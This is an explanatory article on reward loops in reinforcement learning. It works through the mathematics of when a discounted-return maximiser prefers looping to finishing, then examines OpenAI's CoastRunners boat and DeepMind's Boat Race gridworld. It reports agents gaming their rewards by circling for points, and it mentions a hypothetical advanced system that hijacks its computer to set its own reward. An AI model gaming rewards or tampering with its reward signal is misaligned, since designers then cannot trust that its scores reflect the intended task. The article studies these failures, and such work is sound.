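# Reward loops: why reinforcement learning agents collect recurring rewards instead of finishing the task

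## What is a reward loop?

A boat in a racing video game circles inside a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappear, and never crosses the finish line. Its score, which is what its training rewarded, keeps rising.

A reward loop is a sequence of states that an agent can repeat and that gives positive reward each time. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent is a program that acts in an environment, receives numbers as rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It isn't told what the task is and has only the rewards to learn from, so if repeating a loop brings more reward than finishing the task, a good learner ends up repeating the loop. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what is probably the best-known example, a boat in a racing game that circled to collect rewards instead of finishing the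 race.

### The vocabulary, in a very small world

In a simple example of a reward loop, an agent starts in a cell with two exits. One leads into a ring of cells that returns to the start after 10 steps, and on the last of those steps the agent collects an item worth a reward of 1. The item reappears by the time the agent comes round again. The other exit leads down a corridor to a finish line 20 steps away, which the designer wants the agent to reach. Reaching it gives a bonus reward G and ends the run. Every other step gives no reward. Both routes are one-way, so the agent can't wait beside the item for it to reappear.

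A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. Here the agent's cell is enough to identify the state, because the item is always in place whenever the agent can reach it. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state. In the start cell, the agent can enter either the ring or the corridor. Everywhere else, it can only continue along its path.

The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each state and action (or to each transition from one state to another). In the toy world it gives 1 for the step that picks up the item, G for the step over the finish line and 0 for everything else. The *transition function* is the rule for which state follows each state and action. It covers the layout of the ring and the corridor, and the return of a collected item. Every step in the toy world has a certain outcome, but many environments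 have transitions that involve chance. In a worked example in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the action "move" takes the agent from state A to state B with probability 0.8 and leaves it in A with probability 0.2.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, defines it as a function from states to actions, while Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, let it assign probabilities to the actions. Under Klassen's definition, the only choice a policy makes in the toy world is which exit to take from the start cell. The state does not include the number of laps so far, so a policy that sends the agent round the ring once sends it round again at every return. Such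 a policy cannot make the agent do one lap for the point and then go to the finish. To lap the ring and then leave, the agent would need either a lap counter in its state or a policy that picks the exit at random and so leaves the ring sooner or later.

An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a *terminal state*, after which no more reward counts. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. In the toy world, only the finish line is terminal. Crossing it gives the agent a reward of G but also ends the episode, so the agent loses the reward from every lap it could still have made. G therefore has to be weighed against all of that future reward, not just the reward from a single item.

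If the agent valued future rewards by simply adding them up, circling forever would give 1 + 1 + 1 and so on without limit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a robot that travels around a grid and never reaches its goal, and calls the return of any such endless trip infinite. That is true if the rewards keep coming and don't cancel out, but not of every endless trip. The agent can't use infinite totals to choose between policies, because one infinite sum can't be ranked against another.

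The usual way out is the *discounted return*: the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay. Written out, with r₁ for the reward on the first step, r₂ for the reward on the second and so on, it is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. The first step's reward counts in full, so the item on the tenth step of a lap has weight γ⁹. With γ = 0.9, the item is worth about 0.39 from the start cell on the first lap and about 0.14 on the second. With γ = 0.99, those values are about 0.91 and 0.83. At γ = 0, only the very next reward counts, so an agent in the start cell would have no reason to prefer either exit, because neither gives a reward on the first step.

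If γ is below 1, an agent that receives a reward of R on every step has a finite discounted return of R/(1 − γ), which is 10R at γ = 0.9 and 100R at γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher interpret the discounted return as the expected undiscounted total reward if each step had a probability of 1 − γ of ending the run, whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.99, the run would have a 1% chance of ending at each step and would last 100 steps on average.

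Some tasks have a built-in value for γ. Dewanto and Gallagher mention interest rates and robots that somebody may switch off. In the toy world, whoever trains the agent chooses γ. That choice and the size of G together determine whether the ring or the corridor has the larger discounted return.

The last term, *proxy*, means a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. The designer of the toy world wants an agent that finishes, but trains it on points. OpenAI's researchers wanted the same of the boat and trained it on the game score, which they had assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. OpenAI explained that it is often hard or infeasible to capture exactly what an agent should do, so designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

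### What counts as a loop

A reward loop is a closed sequence of states that the agent can repeat, earning a positive total reward each time.

"Closed" means that the agent returns to the same state, not just the same place. If the item in the ring never came back after being collected, the state would have to include whether the item is still there. After one lap, the agent would be back in the start cell but in a different state. It could keep circling, but it would never earn the point again, so the ring would no longer be a reward loop.

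"Total" means the undiscounted sum of rewards and costs over one lap. If every step in the toy world cost 0.05, a lap would still net 0.5 and count as a reward loop. If every step cost 0.15, a lap would lose 0.5 and no longer count, even though the item's reward was unchanged. Whether a loop is worth repeating for an agent that discounts future rewards depends on the alternatives.

Reward loops go by more than one name. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone call the problem "positive circuits". They encountered it when people trained agents by giving the rewards themselves and tended to give positive ones.

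A reward loop can be intentional. The review *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) lists test problems that consist entirely of loops. In one, a robot starts at home and chooses between a 5-state cycle through the printer, worth 5, and a 10-state cycle through the mail room, worth 20. The robot is meant to keep cycling forever, and the test is whether it learns to prefer the longer cycle, which gives twice as much reward per state. Another problem in the review, RiverSwim, has six positions across a river with a current. The best policy is to swim to the far right and stay there, which is a loop of one state. A reward loop becomes a problem when the designer wants the task to end but the agent gets more reward by continuing.

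### Where loops come from

The toy world and the boat race both have respawning rewards, which come from items that reappear after the agent collects them. The environment restores the item, and the agent only has to be there to collect it. The reward per step depends on how long the item takes to reappear. If the item in the ring took 15 steps to return, an agent circling nonstop would find it on every second lap and earn a reward of 1 every 20 steps. If the agent could also stand still, it would do better to wait 5 steps before each pick-up and earn 1 every 15 steps.

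In other cases the agent itself undoes the rewarded event, then repeats it. An agent that earns a point whenever a door opens can shut the door and open it again. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) deals with a less obvious version, in which agents are trained to look through a series of images and keep evidence for later steps of a task. A checking program marks a subgoal as verified once the agent has valid evidence for it and for everything it depends on. If the agent deletes or corrupts that evidence, the subgoal loses its mark, and so do any subgoals that depended on it.

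In a task with five equally weighted subgoals, each one counts for 0.2 of total progress. A rule that gave the agent 0.2 for each subgoal newly marked complete, and never subtracted anything, would give it another 0.2 every time it lost a piece of evidence and found it again. Chen and colleagues instead reward the change in total progress, which subtracts 0.2 when the agent loses the evidence and restores it when the agent finds the evidence again. Any mistakes along the way still bring additional penalties.

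They call a progress reward "loop-neutral" if it sums to zero, without discounting, over every closed sequence of progress values, and add that a reward that breaks this condition rewards the agent for repeating some cycle. That is slightly too strong, because a flat penalty on every step also breaks the condition but makes every cycle sum to less than zero. A progress reward has no reward loop if every cycle sums to zero or less.

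Progress rewards are the remaining source of reward loops. A progress reward is given during a task for moving closer to completion. Designers add it because a single reward at the end of a long task gives the agent very little to learn from. A loop appears when the rule rewards progress but does not penalize moving back. For example, suppose an agent in an open field earns 0.1 for each step towards a goal and nothing for a step away from it. A ten-step circle with five steps towards the goal and five away earns 0.5 per lap, even though there is no item to collect. If each step away instead subtracted 0.1, the lap would earn nothing. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reported a simulated cyclist that rode in circles around its starting point under a one-sided reward of this sort.

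Loops that exploit a reward for progress could be classed with undone events, since a step back undoes a step forward, but they deserve separate treatment because the designer's reasoning is different. A designer who rewards opening a door has overlooked that it can be opened again, while one who rewards progress is trying to guide the agent to the finish. The progress reward then keeps the agent from finishing, because the agent can step back and earn it again.

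A reward that counts progress but doesn't penalize setbacks does not always create a loop. *R2D-RL* (2026), a simulated soccer environment for training teams of agents, offers an optional reward for improving the value of an attack. The team receives it only when that value rises above its highest point so far, and there is no penalty when the value falls. A team therefore gets no reward for regaining lost ground. The highest value so far is in effect part of the state, so returning to an old position doesn't restore the old state, much as with the item that never returns.

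### Two things that look like reward loops

An agent can also repeat itself without earning any reward. *Learning with Value-Ramp* (2016) describes a problem with two states in which the agent obtains a reward by acting in state 1 and may then stay in state 2 for an arbitrarily long time, an outcome the paper calls "rewardless cycles". This can look like a reward loop because the agent keeps cycling or stays in one place without finishing the task. However, the agent's total reward stays flat in a rewardless cycle, whereas it keeps rising in a reward loop.

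In that problem the agent has only one action, so it has nothing to learn, and the paper removes the cycle by changing the environment so that the agent can't stay in state 2. When the agent can choose between actions, a learning method may be able to break a rewardless cycle. *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (2015) studies an algorithm that detects cycles, and compares its effect to unlearning old preferences for actions and then trying new ones at random. Unlearning triggered by a lack of reward would not break a reward loop, because the agent regularly receives reward there.

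Better learning may even make a reward loop more likely. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discuss the boat among many cases in which an agent meets its objective as written but not as intended. They attribute these failures to how the task was specified, not to the learning algorithm, and warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would never reach.

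Tampering with the reward signal itself can also look like a reward loop. As an extreme example, Krakovna and colleagues describe a very advanced system that hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value, so it no longer needs to do anything in the task to score. An agent in a reward loop, by contrast, earns every point under the rules as the designer wrote them, because the boat really hits its targets and the agent in the ring really picks up the item. Krakovna and colleagues therefore treat preventing tampering as a separate problem from designing the reward. Securing the computer that stores the reward would not stop a reward loop, since each lap would still earn the same reward.

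## When does a discounted-return maximiser prefer the loop to the finish?

An agent that maximises discounted return keeps looping when the total discounted value of the laps it could still make exceeds the discounted value of finishing. In the toy world, an agent with γ = 0.99 never collects the finish bonus of 5, even though the bonus is five times the value of the item in the ring.

From here on, a reward on step n has weight γⁿ instead of γⁿ⁻¹, which makes the algebra shorter. This multiplies every option's total by γ, so the break-even points don't change.

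### What the loop is worth

Suppose a lap takes k steps, and let C be the discounted reward from one lap, seen from its start. The second lap brings the same rewards k steps later, so it is worth γᵏC, the third is worth γ²ᵏC, and so on. Call the whole sum L. Everything after the first lap is the same sum again, delayed by k steps, so L = C + γᵏL, which gives

L = C/(1 − γᵏ).

Bertram, Yang and Wei (2018), in *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*, prove a version of this for a world with one rewarded state. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of states, actions, transitions and rewards.) If the reward is r and the shortest way back to the rewarded state takes φ steps, then being in that state is worth r/(1 − γ^φ), counting the first reward in full. Each step away from it multiplies the value by γ. On their open grid, the shortest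 way back is to step off the rewarded cell and on again, so φ is 2. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the value is about 5.3. Because the reward is available on every visit, the agent does best by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells.

### What the finish is worth

Suppose the finish is n steps away and pays G, and let W be the discounted value of anything the agent picks up on the way there. Going straight to the finish is then worth

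F = W + γⁿG.

The sum has no further terms because the terminal state ends the run. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way to write this as an infinite sum, which is to treat termination as entering a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on. An agent that finishes gets W, then G, then zeros forever. An agent that stays in the loop gets another C every k steps instead of those zeros, and the bonus has to make up for the difference.

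The agent therefore prefers the loop when L > F, or written out,

C/(1 − γᵏ) > W + γⁿG.

If the loop begins k steps away, the left side must be multiplied by γ^k, and the discounted rewards the agent collects on the way must be added to it. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both sides by ten and leaves the agent's preference unchanged, so only the rewards' relative sizes matter.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) contains an extreme example. The goal gives a reward of 10, and an intermediate state where the agent can remain gives 100 at each visit, with γ = 0.9. Staying there for ever is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 if the first reward is not discounted. Even if the goal were one step away, its reward would have to exceed 1,000 before the agent left. A designer might notice that the intermediate reward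 is larger than the goal's and correct it, but an agent can still prefer the loop when the bonus for finishing is much larger than any single reward in the loop.

### Why one worthwhile lap leads to endless laps

With γ below 1 and no time limit, doing a few laps for the points and then finishing never earns a higher discounted return than looping forever or finishing immediately, whichever is better.

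Compare leaving now, worth F, with doing one lap first and then leaving, worth C + γᵏF. The lap is worth doing if

C > (1 − γᵏ)F.

The left side is the reward from the lap, and the right side is the value the finish loses by being delayed k steps. Dividing both sides by 1 − γᵏ gives C/(1 − γᵏ) > F, which is the condition for looping for ever. The two conditions are equivalent because the agent ends the lap in the same state, with the same future ahead of it, so if the first lap is worthwhile, the next one is too.

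More generally, m laps followed by the finish are worth

L + γᵏᵐ(F − L).

This equals F when m = 0 and gets closer to L with each lap. Every lap therefore raises the return if L is larger than F, and lowers it if F is larger.

In the toy world with G = 5 and γ = 0.99, finishing at once is worth 4.09. Completing one lap first raises that to 4.60, two laps to 5.07 and ten laps to 7.49, while never finishing is worth 9.46. At γ = 0.95, finishing at once is worth 1.79, and completing one lap first lowers that to 1.67.

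Counting laps or choosing an exit at random would therefore earn the agent nothing extra here. Post and Ye (2012) give the general reason in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*. With discounting and a finite number of states, some best policy depends only on the current state. It doesn't need random choices either, because the value of mixing several actions is an average of their individual values, and at least one of those is as good as the average.

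### The toy world solved

Here k = 10 and n = 20, with 1 point at the end of each lap. Write x for γ¹⁰. One lap is then worth x, laps for ever are worth x/(1 − x), and finishing is worth x²G. The ring wins when x/(1 − x) > x²G, that is, when

G < 1/(x(1 − x)).

The table gives both sides for a bonus of 5, and the break-even bonus for each discount factor.

| γ | One lap (x) | Laps for ever | Finishing, G = 5 | Better choice at G = 5 | Break-even G |
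|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 0.12 | 0.06 | ring | 10.4 |
| 0.85 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 0.19 | ring | 6.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.54 | 0.61 | finish | 4.40 |
| 0.933 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.25 | finish | 4.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 1.49 | 1.79 | finish | 4.16 |
| 0.97 | 0.737 | 2.81 | 2.72 | ring | 5.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 9.46 | 4.09 | ring | 11.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 99.45 | 4.90 | ring | 101 |

The product x(1 − x) is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the break-even bonus is always at least 4. If the bonus is 3, the agent circles for ever at every discount factor above zero. If the bonus is 5, the agent finishes only when γ is between about 0.879 and 0.968.

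The agent prefers the loop for different reasons at the two ends of this window. At the low end, the finish is too distant. When γ is below about 0.85, a single pick-up on step 10 is worth more than the bonus on step 20, so the agent would take the item even if it never came back. At the high end, a single pick-up is worth far less than the bonus, and the agent prefers the loop only because it can collect the item endlessly.

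If the corridor were 10 steps long instead of 20, the break-even bonus would be 1/(1 − x), which always rises with γ. The lower limit on γ would disappear, and an agent with a bonus of 5 would finish at any γ above zero and below about 0.978. Shortening the corridor therefore stops distance from making the agent prefer the loop at low γ, but it hardly changes the upper limit, above which the agent prefers endless laps.

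### As the discount factor approaches 1

When γ is close to 1, a loop is worth roughly its average reward per step times 1/(1 − γ). The ring gives 0.1 per step, so at γ = 0.999 it is worth about 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The finish is never worth more than G, so whatever the fixed bonus, the maximiser prefers the loop once γ is close enough to 1. In the toy world, with a bonus of 1,000, the preference switches at a γ of about 0.9999.

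As Dewanto and Gallagher explain, a policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to, but not including, 1. In the toy world, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to circle, whatever the bonus. With G = 5, the threshold is about 0.968.

They also report Smallwood's 1966 result that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, each with a fixed optimal policy, and that the same policy can be optimal in intervals that don't touch. In the ring with G = 5, for example, circling is optimal when γ is below 0.879 or above 0.968, but not in between. Someone who tested the agent only at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99 would see it circle both times and could easily conclude that the discount factor made no difference.

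Two policies tie at each boundary, so the boundaries can be found by solving a polynomial equation in γ. For the toy world with G = 5, the equation is 5γ²⁰ − 5γ¹⁰ + 1 = 0, and its two roots between 0 and 1 are the ends of the window. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) uses the same idea to bound the threshold in general. Its bound is the largest discount factor below 1 at which any two policies tie in any state, because the optimal policy cannot change above that. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) proves that where such a threshold exists, a Blackwell-optimal policy ties there with one that isn't Blackwell optimal.

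Much of this literature treats the Blackwell-optimal policy as the goal. Dewanto and Gallagher describe policies from lower discount factors as suboptimal by that standard and even ask whether it is ethical to run one in perpetuity. In the toy world, however, the designer wants the policy that finishes the task at γ = 0.95, which is Blackwell-suboptimal. The theory isn't mistaken, since it takes the rewards as given, but the usual advice to raise γ until the optimal policy stops changing can produce a policy that loops.

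### No discounting and no time limit

At γ = 1 the formula for the loop's return divides by zero, and the sum it stood for grows without limit. Knox and Stone apply this to tasks with a goal that ends the episode. If some circuit has positive net reward, repeating it forever gives an infinite return, while reaching the goal gives a finite return however large the reward there, so an optimal policy never reaches the goal. They point out that γ = 1 is the conventional choice for such tasks, where a designer who gives a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal has no positive loop to worry about.

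The conclusion doesn't depend on comparing a finite value with an infinite one, which Dewanto and Gallagher hold is impossible. For any finite bonus, there is a lap after which the circling agent's total stays above the bonus. In the toy world with a bonus of 5, the agent has collected 6 points after 60 steps. With a bonus of 1,000, it is ahead after 1,001 laps.

Setting γ slightly below 1 makes the loop's value finite, but it can still be large. In Knox and Stone's example, a circuit gives an average reward of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99, for a discounted return of about 50. (The paper mistakenly gives the sum as 100.) The human trainer would have to make the route to the goal worth more than 50, probably without knowing this was necessary.

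### A known time limit

A time limit changes the problem more than a discount factor does. If every run ends after a fixed number of steps, the total reward is finite, and Pardo and colleagues note that γ = 1 is then a legitimate choice.

If the toy world has a limit of 100 steps and no discounting, an agent that knows how much time is left can circle until time runs out, completing 10 laps for 10 points. It can instead do 8 laps in 80 steps and use the last 20 to reach the finish, for a total of 8 + G. When G is above 2, it therefore does 8 laps and then finishes.

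The figure of 2 does not depend on the length of the run. With 1,000 steps, the agent would do 98 laps before finishing, and it would still give up only the two laps that fit into the corridor's 20 steps. A modest bonus is therefore enough when there is a step limit, but the agent finishes at the last possible moment, since without discounting it loses nothing by waiting. This suits a designer who doesn't mind when the task gets done, but not one who wants it done quickly.

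Mild discounting hardly changes this. When just enough time remains for the corridor, finishing is worth x²G and two more laps are worth x + x², so the agent finishes if G exceeds 1 + 1/x. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 2.1, compared with 11.6 for the same agent without the time limit.

All of this requires the state to include the time left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with their Last Moment problem. An agent in state A can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, but it can't leave B and receives a reward of −1 there on every later step. The best plan is to stay in A until the final step and then jump. An agent can learn this if it observes the time left; otherwise, its best feasible policy is to stay in A. They found similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. With the remaining time in its input, the robot learned to throw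 itself forward as the run ended, which they call a "photo finish".

An agent that has no clock and always makes the same choice in each cell has only two plans for a 100-step run in the toy world. It can circle throughout for 10 points or leave at once for G points, so it finishes only if G is above 10. Unlike in the discounted case, choosing at random can help here. If G is 9 and the agent leaves with probability 0.3 each time it passes the start cell, it earns about 10.9 points on average. An agent with a clock would earn 17.

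If the agent can see how many steps remain, that number is also part of its state. An agent that returns to the start cell with 90 steps left is therefore in a different state from the one it was in with 100 left. Strictly speaking, its sequence of states is no longer a loop, although it still collects the same item eight times. The argument that one worthwhile lap makes every further lap worthwhile no longer holds, because the agent faces a different future on its ninth return than it did before.

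Many training set-ups have a time limit that isn't part of the task, often just so that the agent can restart from a fresh position. In these cases, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learning algorithm treat the cut-off differently from a real ending by adding the estimated value of the state where the run stopped. They show that this improves learning in tasks without a natural limit. When there is a reward loop, it also restores the original comparison between looping and finishing, because the return of an agent cut off mid-loop still includes the estimated value of the laps it would have made.

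### A task that starts again

In practice, an agent that finishes usually gets another run. A game restarts after the last level, and a robot goes back to its starting position. Finishing may therefore seem to lose the agent nothing, since points in the next run are worth as much as points in this one.

Whether the return after the finish counts as zero depends on how the learner assigns credit across episodes. In the goal-based tasks that Knox and Stone study, a new episode starts after the agent reaches the goal, but the learner doesn't credit the new episode's rewards to actions in the previous one. It therefore still counts the rewards after the finish as zero, even though the agent is already playing again.

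Dewanto and Gallagher use a resetting state instead of a terminal state that leads only to itself. Its only action gives no reward and returns the agent to a starting state. The run never ends, so the natural comparison is average reward per step. In the toy world, the ring gives a reward of 1 every 10 steps, while going down the corridor repeatedly gives G every 20 steps. The agent finishes if G is above 2, or above 2.1 if the reset takes one step.

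With discounting and an instant restart, the corridor becomes a 20-step loop worth x²G per lap, so the same formula gives it a total value of x²G/(1 − x²). This exceeds the ring's value of x/(1 − x) when G is greater than 1 + 1/x. The same threshold applies at the end of a time-limited run, because in both cases the agent is comparing one finish with two laps of the ring. The break-even bonus is about 3.9 at γ = 0.9, 2.1 at 0.99 and 2.01 at 0.999, compared with 4.4, 11.6 and 101 without the restart. Nearly all of the large bonus that a far-sighted agent needs without a restart therefore offsets the future rewards it loses when the run ends.

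Switching to average reward without changing the terminal state would make the problem worse. If the agent receives zero reward forever after finishing, then finishing has an average reward of zero however large G is, and any loop with a positive net reward beats it. Dewanto and Gallagher state that their conversion applies when every policy eventually reaches the terminal state. A world with a reward loop the agent can stay in violates that condition, so the conversion changes which policy is best there.

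### Collected once or for ever

The all-or-nothing behaviour in the toy world is an instance of a more general pattern. Bertram and colleagues prove that an agent following a given policy collects each reward either once or infinitely often. Their proof relies on fairly narrow assumptions: each action's outcome is certain, there is no terminal state, all rewards are positive and depend only on the state, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

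Their claim that the agent collects every reward at least once applies to all possible starting states taken together, because some starting state always lies on the reward. From one particular start, the agent may never go near some of the rewards. The follow-up paper, *Explainable Deterministic MDPs* (2018), accounts for this by determining, for a given start, which rewards the agent will never collect, which it will collect once and which it will collect continuously.

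The toy world doesn't meet their assumptions, because it has a terminal state with no way back from it, but the core of the theorem holds under much weaker ones. Post and Ye describe a fixed policy in a deterministic world as a diagram with one arrow leaving each state, for the action the policy chooses there. If the number of states is finite, an agent that follows the arrows must eventually return to a state it has visited before. From then on it repeats the same cycle, because the same state always leads to the same action and result. The agent therefore follows a path, possibly of length zero, into a cycle, taking each step on the path once and each step on the cycle repeatedly.

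This argument requires a finite number of states, deterministic outcomes, and a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. Rewards need not be positive, and some states may be unreachable from others. A terminal state counts as a one-state cycle with zero reward.

In the toy world, the agent therefore either circles and collects the item for ever, or takes the corridor, collects the bonus once and receives zero reward from then on. With a bonus of 5, the number of laps jumps straight from none to infinitely many as γ rises past 0.968. If the item were inside the corridor, the agent would collect it only once, on its way to the finish, because it couldn't return.

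Designers can sometimes make every intermediate reward collectable only once. Zhai and colleagues study *one-way* intermediate states, which an agent can visit at most once per episode, such as eating a particular pellet in Pacman or picking up a key that it then keeps. Because there are finitely many of these states, the agent eventually runs out of rewards to collect before the goal. The loop formula still gives an upper bound on their value. If one-way rewards of size B are at least h steps apart, their total discounted value, counted from the first one, is at most B/(1 − γʰ), the value of an endless supply at that spacing. If the goal's discounted value exceeds this bound, the agent does better to head directly for it, whatever intermediate rewards are available. One of their conditions for the agent to take the shortest path to the goal amounts to this comparison.

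Zhai and colleagues also compared the two sorts of reward in a small Pacman experiment. The agent gained 10 points for winning and 1 for each pellet, and lost 10 for losing. After 2,500 training episodes it won 98.4% of games, but only 12.9% when it also got 1 point for every action it survived. They report that, with the survival reward, it concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating. That reward is available on every step, so prolonging the game increases the return, as the inequality predicts. But the ghost eventually caught the agent, and the agent's win rate was still rising when training stopped, so this is at best a loop it couldn't sustain.

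### When chance plays a part

When transitions are random, rewards no longer divide neatly into those collected once and those collected for ever. Dewanto and Gallagher's distinction between recurrent and transient states can replace that division. Under a given policy, a *recurrent* state is one that the agent is certain to keep returning to once it has reached it. A *transient* state is one that the agent visits only a finite number of times on average. It can still collect a reward there more than once, for example three times in one run and seventeen in the next.

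Suppose that each pick-up in the toy world is followed by a 5% chance of a crash that ends the run with no bonus, while the corridor is safe. An agent that stays in the ring then collects the item 20 times on average before it crashes. Even at γ = 1 the ring is worth only 20, so any bonus above 20 makes the agent finish. At γ = 0.99 the break-even bonus falls from 11.6 to about 7.9. The risk acts like extra discounting inside the ring only, since γ can be read as the chance that the run continues.

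The agent's choice depends on where the accident leads. If the 5% chance were of being swept into the corridor, the agent would finish every run, but late and by accident. Without discounting, staying in the ring would be worth 20 + G, compared with G for leaving at once, so no bonus, however large, would make the agent leave on its own.

The reasoning about a single lap still holds when transitions are random, provided that γ is below 1. Whenever the agent returns to the start cell, it faces the same probabilities as before, so if entering the ring was the better choice the first time, it is the better choice on every return, even though the number of laps is random. Post and Ye's point about policies that depend only on the current state also holds for random transitions.

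## What happened in the boat race game?

In December 2016, OpenAI reported that its circling boat had outscored human players of the racing game CoastRunners. The short post, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, contains very few numbers. A year later, researchers at DeepMind built a much smaller boat race with public code, so anyone can work out its rewards exactly. This version poses a somewhat different problem from the original game.

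### The lagoon

OpenAI had recently started using Universe, its software for training and evaluating agents, and had an internal benchmark for comparing reinforcement learning systems on racing games, including CoastRunners. Most CoastRunners players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI included the game because it assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

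The agent circled in an isolated lagoon, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. If its timing was as good as Clark and Amodei describe, it was scoring from those targets as fast as the game allowed, because it neither arrived too early nor left them standing for part of each lap.

The boat also repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. OpenAI doesn't report whether the agent lost points for any of this. If it did, the losses were too small to matter, because it still scored more than a player could by completing the course in the normal way. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

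### What OpenAI did not report

Clark and Amodei don't name the learning algorithm or give the discount factor, the number of training runs or the episode length. They also don't say how many points each target gives, how long a target takes to return or whether crossing the finish line earned anything. The inequality between looping and finishing explains why an agent would circle, but nobody can check it on this game because Clark and Amodei omit nearly every quantity in it.

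Even the 20 percent figure depends on the length of the run as well as on how good the loop was. A boat in the lagoon scores at a roughly steady rate, while a player who has finished presumably stops scoring. If the agent was 20 percent ahead at the end of its run, it would have been about 140 percent ahead after a run twice as long and about 40 percent behind after a run half as long.

The human players' goal is also unclear. Someone racing for the finish line isn't trying to maximise points, so a lower score wouldn't mean they played worse.

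Without the number of runs, we cannot tell whether training usually produced an agent that circled in the lagoon or did so only once. Circling scored more points than finishing, but it may not have been the best policy available. If finishing carried a bonus and the episode had a time limit, an agent might have scored even more by circling for most of the run and then racing to the finish.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the experiment. *Incident 65*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the case, lists OpenAI's post as its only report. A clip shows the loop, so there is little doubt that it happened, but it remains a single demonstration.

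### Where was the mistake?

OpenAI describes the game score as a proxy for finishing the race. On this reading, CoastRunners worked as its makers intended, and OpenAI's mistake was to use the score as the training reward instead of something closer to what it wanted, such as finishing.

Krakovna and colleagues, in DeepMind's 2020 post, instead call the points for hitting targets a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that guides an agent towards an outcome. They say this reward changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles, and that shaping rewards can do this when they are not potential-based. A potential-based reward is calculated from a number, the potential, that the designer assigns to each state. Each step earns γ times the potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves.

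If this second reading is right, the agent had a sound reward for finishing, and the mistake was in the form of the extra points added to it. The agent would then have kept racing if those points had been better designed.

OpenAI's account fits the proxy reading better. The target points were already the game's score, not something OpenAI added to help the agent learn, and OpenAI doesn't mention any reward for finishing. If there was none, there was no original preference for the target points to distort. Potential-based points wouldn't then have given the agent a reason to finish either, because adding them to a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good under the usual conditions. The shaping reading works only if the agent was rewarded for finishing. The claim about the optimal policy also goes further than OpenAI's evidence, which shows only that circling scored more than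 finishing.

The targets look more like shaping to a human player. People who start a racing game generally already want to win, and the targets give them something to aim for on the way, whereas the agent had only the points. More generally, a game designed to teach and reward people may not give a learning agent a useful signal, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers.

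A third possibility is that the problem lay in the game world. OpenAI says that the layout of the targets allowed a high score without finishing. If the three targets in the lagoon had stayed down after the first hit, the boat could have scored from them only once under the same scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards, which call for changing the rewards, from environments with too few constraints, which call for changing the environment. They also call the boundary fuzzy, because rewards and environment together define the task. CoastRunners illustrates this, since a designer could have broken the loop by changing either the rewards or the environment.

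The AI Incident Database classifies the case under "Specification", its category for behaviour that doesn't match the designer's intentions. A separate, machine-generated label on the same page, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", is misleading because the agent's only goal was the score OpenAI trained it on.

### A boat race on eight cells

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the CoastRunners problem into Boat Race, one of a set of small test environments. Each environment has a reward function and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers actually want. In Boat Race, the two functions differ on purpose.

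The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall. The middle cell of each side has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent starts in the top-left corner and can move up, down, left or right. Each step gives a reward of -1, and entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow adds 3, for a net reward of 2. There is no finish line, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

The hidden performance measure is the agent's net clockwise movement. In DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds* code, each clockwise move adds 1 and any other move, including a bump into a wall, subtracts 1.

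An agent that sails clockwise as intended alternates between arrow tiles and corners, so its rewards alternate between +2 and −1. After 100 steps it has completed twelve and a half laps, with a total reward of 50 and a performance of 100. The agent can instead step onto the first arrow tile, step back to the corner and repeat. This produces the same sequence of rewards and the same total of 50, but a performance of 0.

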